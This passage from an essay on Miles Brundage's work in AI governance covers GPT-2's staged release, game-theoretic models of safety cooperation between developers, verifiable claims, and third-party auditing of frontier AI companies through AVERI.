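He measured the results partly with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. In the example, inequality falls to zero under either of the first two rules, so the index doesn't show that both developers end up 50% more powerful under the second. People worried about misuse may care most about that difference.

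The model produced many implausible results. Capabilities rose sharply for no good reason, and a programming error sometimes credited developers twice for work they had shared. Brundage never finished the model, but he did learn that people were arguing about openness without specifying what happens when one laboratory reads another's paper.

None of the trials produced a statistically significant result. Brundage had expected this of the scenario workshop, because a calculation beforehand showed that the group was too small. He had also hoped to compare its participants with people who took part in the modelling, but the modelling side never used the same survey. He still concluded that the methods had "substantial potential". The evidence supports the more limited claim that a few days of structured discussion can produce questions and distinctions that experts had missed, but it doesn't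 show that anyone later made a better decision.

Brundage also suggested that experts should make explicit forecasts and check them later, as he had done with his own forecasts for 2017. This would improve their judgement and show which experts were worth consulting, though he admitted that it would not settle disagreements about values. A good record on technical milestones also would not make someone a reliable judge of the chance of catastrophe, because nobody can score those estimates in the same way.

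### Speed and secrecy

Rapid progress in AI raises an objection to responsible innovation, which assumes that there is time to deliberate and that outsiders can see enough of the research to discuss it. The malicious-use report took a year to get from workshop to publication, and deepfakes spread in the meantime. In the British geoengineering project, public funders could delay a test because the engineers needed their money, but funders have no such power over an AI company that pays for its own research.

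Secrecy makes matters worse. Even in 2019, Brundage observed that publications only sometimes described the practical know-how of the leading laboratories. His scenario workshop had suggested that secrecy could increase, with governments classifying much of AI research. He concluded from it that present decisions help determine who will have influence later, and that academics might lose theirs if AI became a security matter. This is a problem for a programme that relies on individual researchers, since they may have the least influence over the most important decisions.

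Anticipation can partly compensate for the speed of AI development. Advocates of scenario planning say it saved Shell from paralysis in the 1970s oil crisis because its managers had already thought about such a shock. AI developers and governments can likewise decide in advance what they would do if a dangerous capability appeared sooner than expected.

Secrecy is harder to answer, because a company can explore scenarios and question its own assumptions in private, but it can't include the public without telling people something about what it is building. Brundage saw this danger in his own methods. He warned that if only a small group adopted them, that group would get the benefits, much as the oil industry had with early scenario planning.

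## Publication, cooperation and outside checks

By 2019, Brundage had decided that his three tasks were incomplete. He wrote in his dissertation that they did not deal with publication and gave only "a weak sense" of how many uses AI has. He added a fourth question about how people can prevent or limit harmful uses of AI, and how developers and others can cooperate to publish and deploy systems responsibly.

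The two gaps are connected because Brundage regarded AI as a general purpose technology, one with many uses across the economy, like electricity. He followed the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, who count only about two dozen such technologies in history. Each has a distinct technical core, plenty of room for improvement, many applications and effects that spill over into other fields. The technical core is the hardest of these to find in AI because the field is a collection of rather different methods, but Brundage thought AI as a whole plausibly qualified.

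Scholars of responsible innovation had often questioned claims of generality for other technologies, but Brundage took AI's generality as given. That generality changes what a researcher can decide. A team that builds a home-care robot chooses what the robot is for, whereas one that trains a language model, a program that predicts likely sequences of text, leaves most of that choice to users, because the same model can produce poems, computer code or propaganda. Copies are easy to make and can be sent instantly, so the decision to publish may be the last one the team fully controls, and none of the original tasks covers it.

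### Many principles, little proven change

Brundage judged responsiveness in AI harshly. Organisations had published plenty of principles, but he found little sign that researchers worked differently as a result. Some principles were too abstract to follow. For example, one of the Asilomar Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference, says research should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", a standard few researchers would admit to failing.

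Other guidelines were specific, but people ignored them. A group working for a British research council had written that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and should make clear that they are machines. Hanson Robotics nevertheless presented its robot Sophia as a being with its own interests, and Saudi Arabia gave the robot honorary citizenship.

More people were working on AI's social effects than before, but work on making AI more capable had grown too. Researchers told Brundage that it was still hard to recruit colleagues for safety work because improving capabilities seemed "sexier". He also described a tendency to call a technology novel when seeking funding and mundane when someone proposes to govern it. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody had measured how the average researcher behaved before and after the principles appeared, so it does not establish whether researchers'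 conduct had changed.

Publication was especially contentious. While preparing the 2018 report on malicious uses, Brundage and his co-authors found AI researchers willing to speculate about misuse but much more sceptical of anything that might change the field's habit of openness. The report seems to have had no direct effect on that habit, but a decision by Brundage's employer did affect it a year later.

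### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Brundage, who worked there, co-wrote the announcement and was second author of the company's report on the release, so he describes these events as a participant.

OpenAI had trained four versions of the model, which differed in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. It published the smallest immediately and withheld the rest, fearing that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

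| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

Staged release means publishing increasingly powerful versions of a system over time. The developer can use what it learns from each version to inform the next release, and to decide whether to withhold the strongest version.

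*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with the company. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's writing after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.

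OpenAI itself monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no progress towards carrying it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

The apparent lack of misuse is therefore hard to interpret. The delay may have helped, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the most capable abusers may have kept quiet. OpenAI also did not fully control the release timetable. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

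Less than an hour after OpenAI released the largest version in November, a free website called Talk to Transformer was offering it to anyone. Staged release had given people time to prepare, but OpenAI had no way to reverse the release afterwards.

Brundage did not recommend the method for everything. GPT-2 was new mainly in its scale, so only people with a lot of computing power could easily copy it, whereas a new algorithm may spread as soon as someone explains it. Withholding a model also requires keeping it secure. Stability AI first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted computers, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

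Staged release resembles the stage-gate in the British geoengineering project, except that the developer, not an outside funder, decided whether to continue. OpenAI also chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that people may think outside testers would lose their early access if they shared unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board choose who gets access and that independent audits take place during the release.

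### When cooperation pays

The case for withholding a model also depends on what competitors do. If one company holds back a model and another releases an equivalent, the first has lost time and prevented little harm. OpenAI discussed GPT-2 with other developers of language models and began to argue that developers should give notice before publishing similar systems. Brundage used game theory to work out when such cooperation is rational.

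In his dissertation, Brundage applied two standard games to states developing AI. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who tries for it alone gets nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two AI developers can each cooperate by taking proper care over safety or defect by cutting corners. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs for one developer.

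| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 |

If the other developer cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* on average and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate will therefore cut corners, even though both would prefer that both be careful.

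Swapping the 4 and the 3 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating is now worth 3*p* and defecting 2 + 2*p*, which is larger for any probability *p*. Reassurance can't solve this, so someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining developers who cut corners.

Brundage presented it as a possibility worth considering that states might be in a stag hunt, but he did not claim to have shown that this was the right model. His reasons were that many countries can have the same software at once, that they can respond to one another's behaviour over time, and that a country that falls behind may still be able to defend itself. He also mentioned a joint international laboratory, or "CERN for AI". In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he later gave this idea as an example of a vague proposal.

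*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) extended the analysis to companies and identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. These factors correspond to the probability and the four payoffs in the example.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | 4 becomes 5 |
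| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Defecting together is worse | 2 becomes 1 |

Any one of these changes to the payoffs lowers the trust required from two thirds to a half, so it makes sense to pursue whichever is easiest.

Askell and colleagues propose four policy steps: promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation, collaborate on shared research and engineering problems, open more of AI development to appropriate oversight, and give developers incentives to meet high safety standards. They do not want companies to stop competing altogether. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customer pressure make it expensive for them to neglect safety. These pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily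 judge a system's risks and much of the harm may fall on people other than the buyers.

The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which isn't true in every market. It also treats cooperation as all or nothing. In practice, a company may cut corners without realising it, or two companies may disagree about whether either has broken an agreement.

Of the five factors, shared upside and shared downside seem the most plausible among leading developers in 2026. They all stand to gain if customers can rely on AI in medicine or finance, and an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for the rest. In *The Launch of AVERI*, a post about the auditing institute he now runs, Brundage reports that scrutiny of a technology often jumps after an accident kills a number of people. He based this on a rough, AI-assisted comparison and warned readers not to take the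 details too seriously.

It looks doubtful that companies will have low advantage, meaning little to gain by cutting corners, or low exposure, meaning little to lose by being careful alone. Askell and colleagues expected a close race to make cutting corners more tempting. In 2024, Brundage predicted that within a few years dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks, which suggests that the leaders will have close rivals. If a better model also helps its owner build the next one sooner, both the gain from cutting corners and the loss from being careful alone increase.

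High trust is also hard to achieve while companies can't see how their rivals behave. When he left OpenAI, Brundage wrote that people assume others will cut corners and have no way to find out whether they do. Even a company that is confident of its own good conduct therefore has a reason to let outsiders check it.

### From principles to verifiable claims

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem of unenforceable principles, which more than 80 AI organisations had published. They asked developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and arguments. For example, a company that says it respects privacy gives its customers very little information, but if it says it deletes their documents after 30 days, an auditor can inspect its systems to check.

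The report compares AI with aviation, where passengers rely on laws, technologies and institutions more than on an aircraft manufacturer's publicity. Its ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. For example, it says developers should pay people who find biases or safety flaws, safety-critical systems should keep records that investigators can use after an accident, and governments should fund computing power for academics so that they can test companies' claims.

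The report's only recommendation on third-party auditing is that a task force study how to conduct and fund it. The auditor might be a government-backed body or a private organisation with the necessary expertise. Either could see trade secrets and personal data that a company has good reason not to publish.

Brundage and colleagues say clearly that verification has limits. Some important claims can't be verified, and a developer whose statements are accurate can still pursue bad aims or ignore the people its systems affect. An audit could confirm that the home-care robot's camera stores no images, but the manufacturer wouldn't learn from it that residents don't want a camera at all.

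Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, leading its policy research and later advising executives and the board on their readiness for increasingly capable AI. He left in October 2024 and said he wanted more freedom to publish, more independence and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. He accepted that companies need some limits on publication and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from researchers with a financial stake in the industry.

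Fortune (2024) put Brundage's departure from OpenAI in the context of an earlier dispute, in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Publication norms that can protect the public from dangerous systems can also protect a company from criticism by its own researchers.

### Auditing the developers

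In 2025, Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that aims to make outside auditing of the most capable AI systems effective and universal. It launched publicly on 15 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a large auditing firm. Its funders include several current and former employees of leading AI companies, but no executives. No single donor provides most of the money.

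The institute sets out its aims mainly in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Brundage and his colleagues want auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards. Auditors would use non-public information, which could include details of training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They would examine the company as well as its models, because a company can cause harm with a system it uses only internally.

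The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but can rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI developers, and they want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so no audit can provide the assurance that a deeply suspicious rival might want.

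An audit can also become outdated within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. The paper therefore recommends stating the conditions under which each finding remains valid and monitoring systems automatically between the more thorough reviews. AVERI's Sean McGregor has worked on BenchRisk, a method for assessing the quality of AI benchmarks. Brundage suggests that auditors could use it to judge a company's internal tests without publishing the test data.

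Auditors may also hesitate to criticise companies they depend on for payment. The paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors, like the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. An earlier comparison by Askell and colleagues suggests that government backing is important. The American nuclear industry's inspection scheme is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, possibly because a federal regulator can penalise nuclear operators.

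Brundage documents the link from the 2016 chapter to his dissertation, which starts from his three questions, adds a fourth, and develops publication and cooperation as problems for responsible innovation. His post on AVERI traces the institute to themes in his earlier publications, specifically to the 2020 proposal for third-party auditing, but it doesn't mention the chapter or responsible innovation.

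Auditing resembles responsiveness, in that an unfavourable finding should make a company change what it does, but this does not show that auditing drew directly on the chapter. Brundage asks researchers to examine their own choices and talk to the public, whereas in an audit outside specialists do the examining and the public mostly reads the results.

Those results may also leave out much of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports, with the full version going to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. A company can have a sound reason to withhold details that could help attackers or competitors, but it could also use that reason as an excuse to hide problems.

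Brundage warns that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. A company could agree to an audit of its strongest practices and delay one of its weak practices.

When an auditor's report is redacted, the public has to trust the auditor's judgement instead of the company's. This is an improvement if the auditor has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but readers still cannot check how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A second auditor with the same access could test the first one's reasoning without revealing anything to the company's rivals.
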